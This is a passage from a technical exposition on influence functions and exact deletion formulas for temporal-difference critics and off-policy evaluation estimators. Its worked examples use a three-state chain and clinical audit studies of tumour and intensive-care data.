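FQE reaches the TD fixed point through a series of regressions, and following them shows what the frozen-target formula omits. Write B = Σ fᵢf′ᵢᵀ, so that C = A − γB. Each round of linear FQE solves

Awₖ₊₁ = b + γBwₖ

When these rounds converge, the inverse of C equals a series:

C⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + (γA⁻¹B)A⁻¹ + (γA⁻¹B)²A⁻¹ + …

The first term alone is the frozen-target formula, and each later term adds the effect passed back through one more transition. For a tabular value function, the influence on V(s) is the frozen-target influence at s, plus γ times its average at the next state, plus γ² times its average two steps ahead, and so on. For transition c and state s₁, the sum is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0.25 = 0.2025.

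If FQE starts from zero in the chain, the rounds look like this:

| Round | V(s₁) | V(s₂) | V(s₃) | Influence of c on V(s₁) | on V(s₂) | on V(s₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.2025 | 0.225 | 0.25 |

The reward in c needs three rounds to reach s₁. If an engineer stops after two, c has no influence on the critic's V(s₁), and the fixed-point formula would be wrong for that critic. Gottesman and colleagues account for this in the version of FQE that averages over neighbouring transitions. They write the values after t rounds as a sum of t terms, and drop the dependence on t only when all trajectories terminate and t is greater than the number of steps in the longest one.

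The same limit applies, less exactly, to deep critics with a target network, whose labels stay fixed between refreshes. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) argues that this makes modern deep Q-learning closer to repeated regression than to online learning without a target network. A reward 200 steps away from a state then needs about 200 refreshes to affect that state's value through bootstrapping alone. Shared features can carry influence faster, since a parameter update at one state also immediately changes the values of similar states. This faster influence is a side effect of how the network generalises, and it may have the wrong size or sign.

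### What the literature already contains

Much of the corrected formula is implicit in older statistical work. The 2008 paper by Ueno and colleagues derives the variance of the TD fixed point for large samples, on the assumption that the true values are linear in the features:

(1/N) C̄⁻¹MC̄⁻ᵀ

Here C̄ is the average of f(f − γf′)ᵀ and M is the average of δ²ffᵀ. The variance is the average outer product of the vectors C̄⁻¹fδ, divided by N, so it can be computed from the fixed-point influences. The square root of the sum of the squared scores therefore gives a standard error. For V(s₁) in the chain, the scores ±0.2025 give a standard error of 0.29, which is large relative to the estimate of 0.405, as expected with two observed rewards.

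*Generalized TD Learning* (Ueno, Maeda and colleagues, 2011) extends the theory to nonlinear critics. It shows that, under certain conditions, every estimating equation in a broad class is a sum of TD errors, each multiplied by a weight that depends only on the past. TD, TD(λ) and their least-squares versions differ only in this weight.

For FQE with a differentiable critic, *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives each round its own parameters and stacks the equations of all rounds into one system. The estimate is the root of that system, and its variance contains one term per round. In each term, an inverse matrix of the frozen-target kind multiplies the average gradient over the states the evaluated policy reaches at that step. This generalizes the series above, and it requires the critic to be able to represent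 the exact target function in every round.

None of these three papers scores individual transitions and checks the scores against retraining. The attribution score C⁻¹fⱼδⱼ follows from their variances by a short derivation, but apart from small examples like the chain, it has not been tested experimentally the way Koh and Liang tested the original formula.

### Transitions that the critic fits exactly

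Fixed-point influence gives a and b a score of 0, just as the frozen-target formula does. This slope is correct because, with any positive weight on a, the equation for s₁ has the same solution, V(s₁) = 0.9V(s₂) = 0.405. At weight 0, the equation disappears and V(s₁) falls to its initial value of 0. A first-order method uses only the slope near weight 1, so it cannot detect this jump.

For a linear critic, deleting a transition with zero TD error changes nothing as long as the remaining data still determine all the parameters. If the transition was the only evidence about some combination of parameters, deleting it makes C singular and leaves that combination at its starting value. The score is 0 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell a redundant transition from an irreplaceable one.

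Influences are often all 0. In a deterministic environment with a table of Q-values, every visit to the same state and action produces the same reward and next state, so all TD errors, and therefore all influences, are 0 at the fixed point. Influences become less informative as a critic fits its targets better, and they are also all 0 for a critic flexible enough to match every target.

There are two cheap checks. The first is to drop the TD error and rank transitions by reward sensitivity, uᵀfⱼ, which in the chain puts a and b at the top with 1 and 0.9. The second is to compute

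1 − (fⱼ − γf′ⱼ)ᵀC⁻¹fⱼ

This number is 0 for an irreplaceable transition and close to 1 for a transition with many similar ones. It is 0 for a and b, and 0.5 for c and d. The exact deletion formulas for linear critics divide by it, which is why the first-order estimate for c was half the true effect. Neither check reveals a group of identical transitions that are redundant individually but not as a group.

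### When C is close to singular

The formula multiplies by the inverse of C, so it gives very large scores when C is nearly singular, which can happen when the discount γ is near 1. If a state always leads back to itself, each of its transitions adds 1 − γ to C and 1 to A. Fixed-point influence is then 10 times the frozen-target influence at γ = 0.9, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. This amplification reflects a real effect, because a small error in a reward that the agent collects at every step accumulates over the whole future.

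Off-policy data can cause a worse problem. Consider a critic with a single parameter w that gives two states the values w and 2w. Transition p leads from the first state to the second, and transition q leads from the second back to itself. At γ = 0.9, p adds 1 × (1 − 1.8) = −0.8 to C, and q adds 2 × (2 − 1.8) = 0.4. An agent that really moved to the second state and stayed there would record many more copies of q than of p. A log from another policy can have any mixture:

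| Copies of q for each p | C | A | What TD does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 13 | converges |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | has no unique fixed point |
| 1 | −0.4 | 5 | diverges |

With three copies, fixed-point influence is 32.5 times the frozen-target influence, and FQE needs about 22 rounds to halve its distance from the fixed point. With one copy, training would never reach the fixed point, but the formula still gives an influence for it, with the opposite sign. A is positive in every row, so its sign does not reveal the problem. Piché and colleagues mapped the same effect in a two-state problem with γ = 0.995. TD(0) converged for every choice of features when the data matched the policy, but diverged over a large region when one state was heavily over-represented.

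The published theory does not help here, because Ueno and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume that the matrix C is invertible. An engineer should check the smallest singular values of C before trusting any score. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to C makes the scores less extreme. If the critic was trained with an L2 penalty on its parameters, this term belongs in the formula. Otherwise it introduces a bias, and a large enough multiple reduces every score to little more than the similarity of two feature vectors times a TD error.

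Koh and Liang could use conjugate gradients, a standard method for large linear systems, because their matrix was symmetric and positive definite. With C, that method can fail without an error message. A solver for general matrices, such as GMRES, uses the same matrix-vector products, each of which takes two dot products per transition.

### The max and the changing policy

So far the policy has been fixed, but in Q-learning C depends on which action is best in each next state. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) notes that the optimal Q-values are linear in the expected rewards as long as those best actions stay the same. Under the same condition, the fixed-point formula applies with the greedy action in f′.

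How long they stay the same depends on the margin between actions. If s₁ has the exit again, now with a reward of 0.4, just below the chain's 0.405, the influence of c on the value of s₁ is still 0.2025 at full weight. Once the weight of c drops below 97.6%, the exit becomes the better action and the value stays at 0.4. The influence of c is then 0, and the exit's record, which had no influence at full weight, has all of it. A first-order score describes influence only on the critic's current side of this switch.

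In this example the value has a kink but no jump, because both actions have the same value at the moment of the switch. The greedy action does change abruptly, and with it the states the agent then visits and the return it earns. In double Q-learning, one critic picks the action and another supplies its value, so the target jumps when the first critic changes its choice and the two disagree about the new action. In actor-critic methods, the fixed-point formula covers only the critic's response to a fixed actor, and omits the change in the actor and its effects.

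A simple precaution is to record, with every score, the gap in value between the best and second-best actions in the states that matter. If the predicted change exceeds this gap, only retraining will give a reliable answer.

### Critics that never settle

For a neural network, the same derivation gives a matrix of gradients in place of C:

J = Σ [∇Vᵢ(∇Vᵢ − γ∇V′ᵢ)ᵀ − δᵢ∇²Vᵢ]

and the influence on the parameters is J⁻¹∇Vⱼδⱼ. The second term in the bracket is new, because the gradients of a nonlinear critic change as its parameters do. In the theory of Ueno and colleagues it averages out if the critic can represent the true values, so one can usually drop it.

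The larger difficulty is that the derivation starts from a fixed point, and deep critics rarely reach one. Training stops when the budget runs out or the agent performs well enough. Fu and colleagues saw Q-learning diverge in only 0.9% of their experiments on small environments, but a critic can avoid divergence without its summed updates ever reaching zero. Even at a fixed point, J is singular if the network has more parameters than there are transitions.

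One workaround is to treat the last hidden layer as a fixed set of features and apply the linear formula to it. Lobo and colleagues built their critics this way, with features from the second-to-last layer of a trained Q-network. For a TD critic, one would compute f and f′ from that layer, solve Cw = b, and compare the resulting values with the network's. If they are close, the linear scores describe the last layer reasonably well. If they differ, the network was not at a fixed point and the scores apply to a different critic. Either way, the scores leave out how each transition shaped the features. The alternative is to follow the training steps.

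### Monte Carlo, n-step and λ-returns

With Monte Carlo regression, whose labels are fixed, the matrix is A and the standard formula holds, provided that the unit of attribution is a whole trajectory. Removing a trajectory τ takes its states and its labels out together and leaves all other labels as they were. Its influence is

A⁻¹ Σ fₜ(Gₜ − V(sₜ)), summed over the steps t of τ

where Gₜ is the return observed from step t. Removing a single transition is a different matter. Every earlier state in the episode has a label that includes its reward, so the labels would have to change or keep a reward that is no longer in the data.

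Monte Carlo regression on the chain requires knowing which transitions belong to the same episode. Suppose a, b and c form one episode, and d is a separate episode that starts in s₃. Monte Carlo regression then gives V(s₁) = 0.81, because the only episode through s₁ ended with reward 1. If d had ended the long episode and c had been the short one, V(s₁) would be 0. TD gives 0.405 in both cases because it ignores which episode each transition came from.

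Monte Carlo regression still gives fitted items influence scores of zero. The long episode is the only one that visits s₁, and its error there is 0, so its influence score on V(s₁) is also 0. Yet deleting the episode changes V(s₁) from 0.81 to 0.

Trajectories are also the statistically safer unit. Zhang and colleagues resample whole episodes to estimate the error of FQE, because transitions within an episode depend on one another and resampling them separately can give inconsistent results.

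Many critics use targets between the two extremes. An n-step target adds up n observed rewards before it bootstraps:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

The λ-return is a weighted average of the n-step targets for all n, where λ = 0 gives TD(0) and λ = 1 gives Monte Carlo. In the chain, with the episodes as above, the values and the influence of the short episode d are:

| Target | V(s₁) | V(s₂) | Influence of d on V(s₁) | Influence of d on V(s₂) |
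|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step (TD(0)) | 0.405 | 0.45 | −0.2025 | −0.225 |
| Two-step | 0.405 | 0.9 | −0.2025 | 0 |
| λ-return, λ = 0.5 | 0.6075 | 0.675 | −0.10125 | −0.1125 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The frozen-target formula gives 0 for every entry in the last two columns, so its error shrinks as the targets rely less on the critic. With n-step targets, the matrix becomes Σ f(f − γⁿf⁽ⁿ⁾)ᵀ, where f⁽ⁿ⁾ holds the features n steps later. *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning* (2019) uses the corresponding matrix for k-step returns to prove that, under certain conditions, a large enough k guarantees convergence even for nonlinear critics. When γ is close to 1, a moderate n reduces the attribution error only slightly. With γ = 0.99 and n = 5, for example, the bootstrapped estimate still has a weight of 0.95 in the target. Most of the reduction comes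 from windows long enough to reach the end of the episode.

For λ-returns the formula needs one more ingredient, the eligibility trace, a running sum of the features seen so far in the episode. *Implicit Temporal Differences* (2014) gives the standard update as eₜ = γλeₜ₋₁ + fₜ, with the trace in the place of fₜ in the TD update. The matrix is then

C_λ = Σ eₜ(fₜ − γf′ₜ)ᵀ

The trace depends only on past and current states, so it meets the conditions that Ueno and colleagues set for an instrumental variable. In the chain, the entry of C_λ that links s₁ to s₂ is −0.9(1 − λ), which is −0.9 for TD(0) and 0 for Monte Carlo. At λ = 1, the terms within each complete episode cancel in pairs, so C_λ equals A.

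When λ > 0, reweighting only transition j's own update moves the parameters by C_λ⁻¹eⱼδⱼ. Deleting the transition would also change the traces of all later steps in the episode. Similarly, with n-step targets, each reward appears in up to n labels. For both kinds of critic, the trajectory is the smallest unit that one can remove without changing the labels or traces of the remaining data.

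## Exact influence in off-policy evaluation

Influence functions approximate the effect of deleting a record because refitting a model once per record takes too much computation. Some estimators used in off-policy evaluation are simple enough that a short formula gives the exact estimate a refit without the record would produce. Gottesman and colleagues derived such formulas for two kinds of FQE and for five estimators that use importance weights. They used the formulas to build an audit in which an expert reviews the few records that an estimate depends on most.

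The audit holds the evaluated policy fixed, so Rege classes it as a study of an estimator's sensitivity rather than of how a learning system would have turned out with a different history. In the intensive-care study, the policy came from one set of 346 patient trajectories and the evaluation from another, so deleting an evaluation record could not change the recommended treatments.

Statisticians also use "influence function" in a related but different sense. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) derives the efficient influence function for policy values. This function describes how the true value responds to small changes in the distribution that generates the data, and its variance limits how accurate any well-behaved estimator can be in large samples. It does not measure how a particular fit changes when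 one record is removed.

### The audit, step by step

The procedure is the same for every estimator:

1. Estimate the policy's value v̂ from the full dataset.
2. For each transition j, compute the total influence Iⱼ = v̂₋ⱼ − v̂, where v̂₋ⱼ is the estimate from the dataset without j.
3. Divide by the estimate to get a relative influence, |Iⱼ|/|v̂|.
4. Flag every transition whose relative influence exceeds a threshold. Gottesman and colleagues used 0.05, so a flagged transition moves the estimate by more than 5%.
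5. Check where each flagged transition leads, and show an expert those that the data cannot settle.

If step 4 flags no transitions, the evaluation appears reliable. Otherwise, the expert judges whether each flagged transition's recorded state and action are likely to lead to the recorded next state. If the expert accepts them all, the analyst can keep some confidence in the estimate. If the expert rejects one as an artefact or a freak case, the analyst can declare the evaluation unreliable, delete the transition and recompute, or restrict the result to patients whose estimates do not depend on it.

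No expert is needed to diagnose a flagged transition that leads to a dead end, meaning a state where the log has no similar record of the action the policy would choose. The estimator has no data to continue from there, so it assigns the rest of the episode a value of 0. The conclusion of the audit is then that this dataset cannot support an evaluation of this policy. The default of 0 can also overestimate the policy's value. In the intensive-care data, every reward lies between −1 and 0, so a dead end receives the best possible value.

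When a run of transitions has the same influence, as a, b and c did in the three-state chain, the audit shows the expert only one of them. One is enough to judge the size of their shared effect, but not whether the others were recorded correctly. If b were a recording error, an expert who saw only a would miss it. Displaying the surrounding records too, as the intensive-care study did, helps the expert catch such errors.

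A weakness of the normalisation in step 3 is that adding a constant to every reward changes the result. For example, an influence of 0.1 is 10% of an estimate of −1, but only 1% if the constant shifts that estimate to 10. When episodes have equal length, the constant doesn't affect how policies compare, but it changes which transitions the audit flags. If the purpose is to choose between two policies, it is better to normalise by the gap between their estimated values, because a transition matters when deleting it could reverse the choice.

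### Deleting a transition from linear FQE

For a linear critic of state-action values, let f hold the features of the recorded state and action, and f′ those of the next state with the action that the policy would take there. As in the previous section, the parameters w solve Cw = b. Deleting transition j subtracts fⱼgⱼᵀ from C and rⱼfⱼ from b, where gⱼ = fⱼ − γf′ⱼ. Because fⱼgⱼᵀ is the product of just two vectors, the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one:

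(C − fⱼgⱼᵀ)⁻¹ = C⁻¹ + C⁻¹fⱼgⱼᵀC⁻¹ / (1 − hⱼ), where hⱼ = gⱼᵀC⁻¹fⱼ

Multiplying this by b − rⱼfⱼ gives the refitted parameters. Most of the terms cancel, because gⱼᵀw equals rⱼ − δⱼ, and what remains is

w₋ⱼ = w − C⁻¹fⱼδⱼ / (1 − hⱼ)

This is the first-order estimate divided by 1 − hⱼ, the quantity the previous section used to find irreplaceable transitions. Here hⱼ is the transition's leverage. In the tabular case, if no episode revisits a state, hⱼ is 1 divided by the number of recorded transitions from that transition's starting state.

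For transition c in the chain, C⁻¹f = (0.405, 0.45, 0.5), the TD error is 0.5 and h is 0.5. The change in V(s₁) is therefore −0.405 × 0.5/0.5 = −0.405, which matches the result of deleting c and refitting. The formula gives the following for all four transitions:

| Transition | TD error | h | First-order effect on V(s₁) | Formula with 1 − h | Effect after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0/0 | −0.405 |
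| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0/0 | −0.405 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2025 | −0.405 | −0.405 |
| d | −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.2025 | +0.405 | +0.405 |

Records a and b are each the only record that leaves its state, so h is 1 for both and the formula divides zero by zero. A small ridge term fixes this if the critic starts at zero. With 0.01 added to the diagonal of C, the TD errors of a and b are no longer exactly zero, and the formula gives −0.395 for both. This is close to the true effect and gets closer as the ridge term shrinks.

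With off-policy data, h can also equal 1 for a transition that has many copies. In the one-parameter example from the previous section, with three copies of q for one p, C is 0.4 and each copy of q contributes 0.4, so h is 1 for each copy. If p has reward 1 and q has reward 0, the TD error of q is −0.5, and the formula divides a nonzero number by zero. Deleting one copy of q leaves equations with no solution. Deleting a transition multiplies the determinant of C by 1 − h. If h is greater than 1, the determinant changes sign, and a critic that converged on the full data would diverge on the remaining data. The formula still returns a finite number, so an analyst should check h before using the score.

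The published version reaches the same result in two updates, first removing fⱼfⱼᵀ from C and then adding back γfⱼf′ⱼᵀ. Gottesman and colleagues include the discount in the next-state features and then multiply by it again, so code that follows the notation literally would discount by 0.81 instead of 0.9. In the chain, V(s₁) would then be 0.328 instead of 0.405. The matrix left after the first update can also be singular when the final one is not. For a state with ten identical transitions back to itself and γ = 0.9, C is 10 × 0.1 = 1, so removing fⱼfⱼᵀ leaves 0 and the first update fails. The one-step formula has h = 0.1 and works normally.

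The same algebra can delete a whole trajectory. *Adaptive Lambda Least-Squares Temporal Difference Learning* (Mann, Penedones and colleagues, 2016) applies one such update for each transition in the trajectory, with eligibility traces in place of f when λ is above 0. Each update takes on the order of D² operations for D features. The paper uses these updates to choose λ by cross-validation, which requires a refit without each trajectory in turn, and shows that all the refits together take about as much computation as one ordinary fit. The method works equally well for attribution, and deleting whole trajectories avoids the problem that a single transition cannot be cleanly removed from λ-returns.

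### Nearest-neighbour FQE

Gottesman and colleagues ran their audit with a different, nonparametric estimator. It estimates the value of a state and action by averaging bootstrapped targets over neighbouring transitions, meaning all recorded transitions whose starting state and action lie within a fixed distance. The target for neighbour j is yⱼ = rⱼ + γq′ⱼ, where q′ⱼ is the estimated value of j's next state under the policy. Each estimate is a weighted sum of the recorded rewards, qᵢ = Σₖ Φᵢₖrₖ, where Φᵢₖ is the reward sensitivity from earlier sections.

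Deleting transition j changes the value at i in two ways. The direct effect occurs if j is one of i's own neighbours, because the average then loses a member. Removing one member from an average of n numbers changes it by (average − member)/(n − 1). The indirect effect comes through every transition k whose next state has j as a neighbour. The value of that next state changes by the same rule, and a change of x in it has the same effect on the value at i as adding γx to the reward of k. With Nᵢ neighbours at i and N′ₖ at the next state of k, the sum is:

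Iᵢⱼ = (qᵢ − yⱼ)/(Nᵢ − 1) + γ Σₖ Φᵢₖ(q′ₖ − yⱼ)/(N′ₖ − 1)

If j is the only neighbour of k's next state, that value becomes 0, and −q′ₖ replaces the fraction in the sum. The published formula lacks this minus sign.

Both cases hold in the chain. Transition c is not a neighbour of a, so deleting it affects V(s₁) only through b, whose next state s₃ has two neighbours, c and d. The value at s₃ changes by (0.5 − 1)/1 = −0.5, and γΦ for a and b is 0.9 × 0.9, so V(s₁) changes by −0.405. Transition b is the only neighbour of a's next state, so deleting it lowers that state's value by 0.45 and V(s₁) by 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. Without the minus sign, deleting b would appear to raise V(s₁).

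This formula is exact only if the data contain no route from the affected states back to the neighbourhood of the deleted transition, though Gottesman and colleagues describe it as exact. The weights Φ come from the full dataset, so along such a route they still count the deleted record. Suppose a state has two records, one that ends the episode with reward 1 and one that returns to the same state with reward 0. At γ = 0.9 the value is 0.909. Deleting the record that ends the episode leaves only the loop, so the value falls to 0, a change of −0.909, but the formula gives −0.165. This situation is plausible in clinical data, because consecutive records of a stable patient can easily be neighbours. Rerunning FQE without each flagged transition takes little computation, but it does not find transitions that the formula underrated and the audit never flagged. Linear FQE does not have this problem,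 because its formula updates the inverse itself and gives −0.909 for the same two records.

An experiment on a simulated navigation task shows which transitions the nearest-neighbour estimator depends on. An agent moves across a plane and collects reward along its usual path. The researchers removed most of the transitions from two regions and compared influences over 200 randomly generated datasets. The remaining transitions had much more influence than those in a dense region if they were on the way to the reward, and almost none if their region led to no reward. The audit therefore directs the expert to transitions in places where data are scarce and the outcome matters, and ignores those that the evaluated policy would never use.

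### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs no critic. It averages the returns in the log and weights each trajectory by how much more likely it would be under the evaluated policy than under the policy that collected the data. The weight w is a product of one ratio per step, the evaluated policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the logging policy's probability. In the standard estimator, v̂ is the average of wg over the N trajectories, where g is a trajectory's return. The effect of deleting trajectory j follows from the rule for removing a member from an average:

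Iⱼ = (v̂ − wⱼgⱼ)/(N − 1)

The weighted estimator (WIS) divides by the total weight W instead of N, and the effect becomes

Iⱼ = wⱼ(v̂ − gⱼ)/(W − wⱼ)

Gottesman and colleagues give similar formulas for estimators that weight each reward separately and for doubly robust estimators, which combine importance weights with a fitted critic. They hold the critic fixed in the doubly robust formulas, which therefore omit a trajectory's effect on the critic.

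These formulas explain why different estimators flagged different trajectories in the same cancer data. In a log of 100 trajectories where both estimators give v̂ = 10, deleting a trajectory with weight 20 and return 10 changes the standard estimate by (10 − 200)/99, or about −1.9, which is 19% of the value. It does not change the WIS estimate, because the trajectory's return equals the weighted average. A trajectory with weight 0 also has no influence on WIS, but it does affect the standard estimate because it counts toward N.

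WIS influence has the simpler form Iⱼ = u × (weighted average return of the other trajectories − gⱼ), where u is trajectory j's share of the total weight. The weights often determine the result because they are products over many steps and soon become very uneven. If a logging policy picks the evaluated policy's action 85% of the time, only about one trajectory in 131 agrees with a deterministic policy for 30 steps. Each such trajectory gets a weight of 131, and all the others get 0.

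*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a system in which a language model proposes doses and a critic chooses among them. The 500 held-out intensive-care patients had an effective sample size of 1.9, meaning they were only as informative as 1.9 equally weighted patients. One patient held two thirds of the total weight, even though the researchers had capped the ratio at each step at 20. Patients' returns lay between −1 and 1, so deleting that patient could change a WIS estimate by as much as 1.3. A policy trained only to imitate the clinicians did hardly better, with an effective sample size of 2.46, because small differences at each step multiply over a stay. The researchers used a doubly robust estimate alongside FQE, which does not use these weights.

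For patients from a second hospital, Pei and colleagues limited the concentration of weight in advance by mixing the policy with the clinicians' estimated behaviour until no validation patient held more than 10% of the weight at any step. By the formula above, this also limits how far one patient can move a WIS estimate. However, the evaluation then describes the mixture, which may be much closer to current practice than the policy the hospital is interested in.

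Weighted importance sampling (WIS) did better in another kind of test. When Lobo and colleagues corrupted recorded states instead of deleting records, the estimates from WIS and a related estimator that normalises the weights at each step usually changed least. The researchers suggest that normalisation limits the effect of any single data point. The exception was Mountain Car, a task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, where WIS was among the worst. Their attack changed the estimated logging policy a little for many records. This differs from losing a patient who holds two thirds of the weight, and an estimator can withstand one disturbance but fail under the other.

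### What the calculations cost

In the table below, N is the number of transitions, D the number of features, n₀ the number of initial transitions that follow the evaluated policy, and T the number of FQE rounds. Each entry gives the order of growth of the computation.

| Estimator | Item deleted | Computing the estimate | Computing all influences on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear FQE, as published | transition | ND² | ND³ |
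| Linear FQE, one-step formula | transition | ND² | ND² |
| Nearest-neighbour FQE | transition | N²T | Nn₀ |
| Importance sampling | trajectory | one pass over the data | constant per trajectory |

The one-step formula saves a factor of D because it multiplies matrices only by vectors. Solving for u once, as in the previous section, also works for the policy value. Replacing f(s) with f̄, the average feature vector of the initial states under the policy, gives a total influence of −(uᵀfⱼ)δⱼ/(1 − hⱼ) for each transition j.

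For nearest-neighbour FQE, the number of neighbours determines how much computation each influence takes, and Gottesman and colleagues expect this number not to grow with the dataset. They also argue that one can skip any transition that is a neighbour of very many next states, because its influence must be below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.05 and a highest possible value twice the estimate, the cutoff is 40 next states. Computing the influences therefore takes less computation than the evaluation itself. Deep critics have no comparable formula, so each exact deletion requires retraining.

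### Evidence from simulated cancer patients

Gottesman and colleagues first tested the audit on a simulator of tumour growth in which the true value of a policy is known. Each step is one month, and the state has four variables. The evaluated policy gives chemotherapy for 15 months and then stops until month 30. The logging policy mostly followed it but sometimes acted at random. They show four datasets, all with a threshold of 0.05:

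| Dataset | Error of the estimate | What the audit flagged | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many trajectories, no randomness in the tumour's response | under 1% | nothing | reliable |
| Fewer trajectories, no randomness | 38% | a very influential sequence that ends in a dead end | cannot be evaluated |
| Some randomness | 8% | several transitions on the expected course of treatment | an expert would accept them |
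| More randomness | 23% | transitions that start near the expected course and then depart from it sharply | an expert would reject them |

The conclusions match the errors, and the 38% case is useful because the warning didn't depend on knowing the right answer. The evidence is still thin. The researchers chose the four datasets to illustrate the four outcomes, so the results don't give a rate of false alarms or missed errors. No clinician reviewed the simulated patients, so the last two conclusions are the researchers' predictions of what a clinician would decide. In the third dataset, the audit would also have approved an estimate that was wrong by 8%, which is more than the 5% threshold for a single record.

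### Evidence from intensive care

The second test used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The researchers selected patients with repeated low blood pressure and worked with an intensive-care physician to define the problem. The state had 29 variables, including blood pressure, urine output, level of consciousness and past treatments. The 16 actions combined four dose levels of intravenous fluid with four of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward depended on the next blood pressure reading. The policy being evaluated recommended the most common treatment among the 50 most similar recorded states, so the evaluation estimated how well a tool that suggests common practice would perform.

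The evaluation set held 346 trajectories with 6,863 transitions. The audit flagged six transitions, fewer than one in a thousand, and the physician could examine each one with the records before and after it. The paper describes two of these reviews.

In one transition, a patient's blood pressure appeared to drop dangerously low and the patient received no treatment. This record had a 29% influence on the policy's estimated value. The readings just before and after were stable, the patient was alert, and urine output was normal. The physician concluded that the low reading was a measurement error or a brief episode of no clinical importance. When the researchers replaced it with the patient's most recent normal value, 80 mmHg, and reran the evaluation, the audit no longer flagged the transition.

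In the other case, a patient's consciousness and blood pressure suddenly worsened, but treatment appeared only at the next time step. The physician attributed this to a wrong time stamp. The researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, and this transition also lost its high influence.

The physician reviewed six records and found two plausible data errors that random checks among nearly 7,000 records would probably have missed. Because the true value is unknown, this test cannot show that the corrected estimate was more accurate. The corrected transitions lost their influence, but this shows only that the estimate no longer depends on them. The procedure also leaves errors in the data if their influence falls below the threshold. The paper shows the other four flagged transitions, two of them from the same trajectory, but reports no diagnosis for them.

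### When low influence is misleading

Gottesman and colleagues caution that an evaluation without influential transitions can still fail in many ways. For example, if the hospital's software had logged every treatment one step late, the error would have affected every record equally, so no single record would have stood out. An unrecorded factor that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes would not have made any single record stand out either.

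Deleting records one at a time also misses errors shared by a group of records. Suppose 100 transitions leave a state, half with reward 1 and half with reward 0. Deleting one rewarded record changes the state's value by 1%, well below the threshold. If a faulty monitor produced ten of the rewarded records, deleting all ten changes the value by 11%.

Statisticians have studied this problem for ordinary regression as data dropping, which asks whether removing a very small share of the records can reverse a study's conclusion. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) cites a microcredit trial in which removing 15 of more than 16,500 households gives a statistically significant result of the opposite sign. Trying every group of 16 households would take more than 10⁴⁶ years at one second per analysis, so researchers use shortcuts. One ranks records by influence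 score, takes the highest and adds up their scores. Another does the same with the exact effect of deleting each record alone, which for regression differs from the influence score by a factor like 1/(1 − h). A greedy method removes the most influential record, refits, recomputes all the effects and repeats.

Huang and colleagues tested these shortcuts, along with methods based on mathematical optimisation, on linear regressions in which dropping less than 1% of the data would change the sign of a coefficient. Adding up scores failed in realistic cases. One outlier can hide another (masking), and a record with very high leverage and a small residual has a low score even though the fit depends on it. Transitions a and b in the chain are extreme examples. Only the greedy method with exact deletions passed every test.

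The greedy method carries over easily to linear FQE. After each deletion, the analyst updates C⁻¹ with the Sherman–Morrison formula and recomputes δ and h. Deleting 1% of the intensive-care records would take 68 rounds. But Huang and colleagues tested the method only on regression, and a critic's values depend on long chains of records, so greedy deletion can miss a group of records with a large joint effect. Suppose the log holds two copies each of a and b, and 100 records leave s₃, half of them rewarded. Deleting one copy of a or b changes nothing. The largest single effect comes from a record at s₃, about 1%, so the greedy method deletes two of these and lowers V(s₁) by about 2%, whereas deleting both copies of b would lower it to 0.

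The leverage h does reveal this weakness, since it is 0.5 for each copy of a and b and 0.01 for each record at s₃. Reporting h next to each influence score can therefore show where an estimate depends on very few records, even if those records agree with one another. In nearest-neighbour FQE, the number of neighbours at each state along the policy's path gives the same information.

### Experts who supply missing outcomes

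Later work uses experts to supply the information missing at dead ends, which an audit can only identify. In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023), clinicians annotate what they think would have happened if a patient had received a different treatment, and the estimator uses these annotations alongside the recorded outcomes. Predicting an event that never took place is harder than the expert's task in the audit, which is to judge whether a recorded event is typical.

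Annotations can be wrong, and a wrong annotation at a poorly covered state could have as much influence as the records the audit is designed to catch. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) therefore incorporates annotations into doubly robust estimators, which combine importance weights with a reward model. In tests that included real health records, this was the most robust strategy when the reward model was misspecified and the annotations were inaccurate. The estimators apply to contextual bandits, which involve a single decision with an immediate outcome, so a wrong annotation cannot affect earlier states as it would through a bootstrapped critic. *APRIL* (2025) uses language models instead of clinicians to annotate decisions about giving patients potassium and sodium, and it also treats each decision separately.

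## Attributing decisions to trajectories by retraining without them

Finding the exact effect of removing a trajectory from a deep critic's training data requires retraining the critic, so testing each trajectory in a dataset of 717 would take 717 extra training runs. Deshmukh and colleagues needed only eight because they removed one cluster of similar trajectories at a time. Their method explains an agent's choice of action, and with a few changes it can explain the value a critic gives to a state.

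### The method in five steps

The method starts from an offline dataset and an agent that has learned from all of it. The analyst then takes these steps:

1. Turn each trajectory into a vector. A sequence model, which is a network that learns to predict the next element of a sequence, reads the observations, actions and rewards in order and produces one output for each. The average of the outputs is the trajectory's embedding.
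2. Cluster the embeddings with X-means, a version of k-means clustering that also chooses the number of clusters.
3. Embed whole datasets. Add up the embeddings of a dataset's trajectories, divide by a constant, and apply a softmax, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1. Do this for the full dataset and for each complementary dataset, which is the full dataset minus one cluster.
4. Train a new agent on each complementary dataset, with the same algorithm, settings and initial weights as the original agent.
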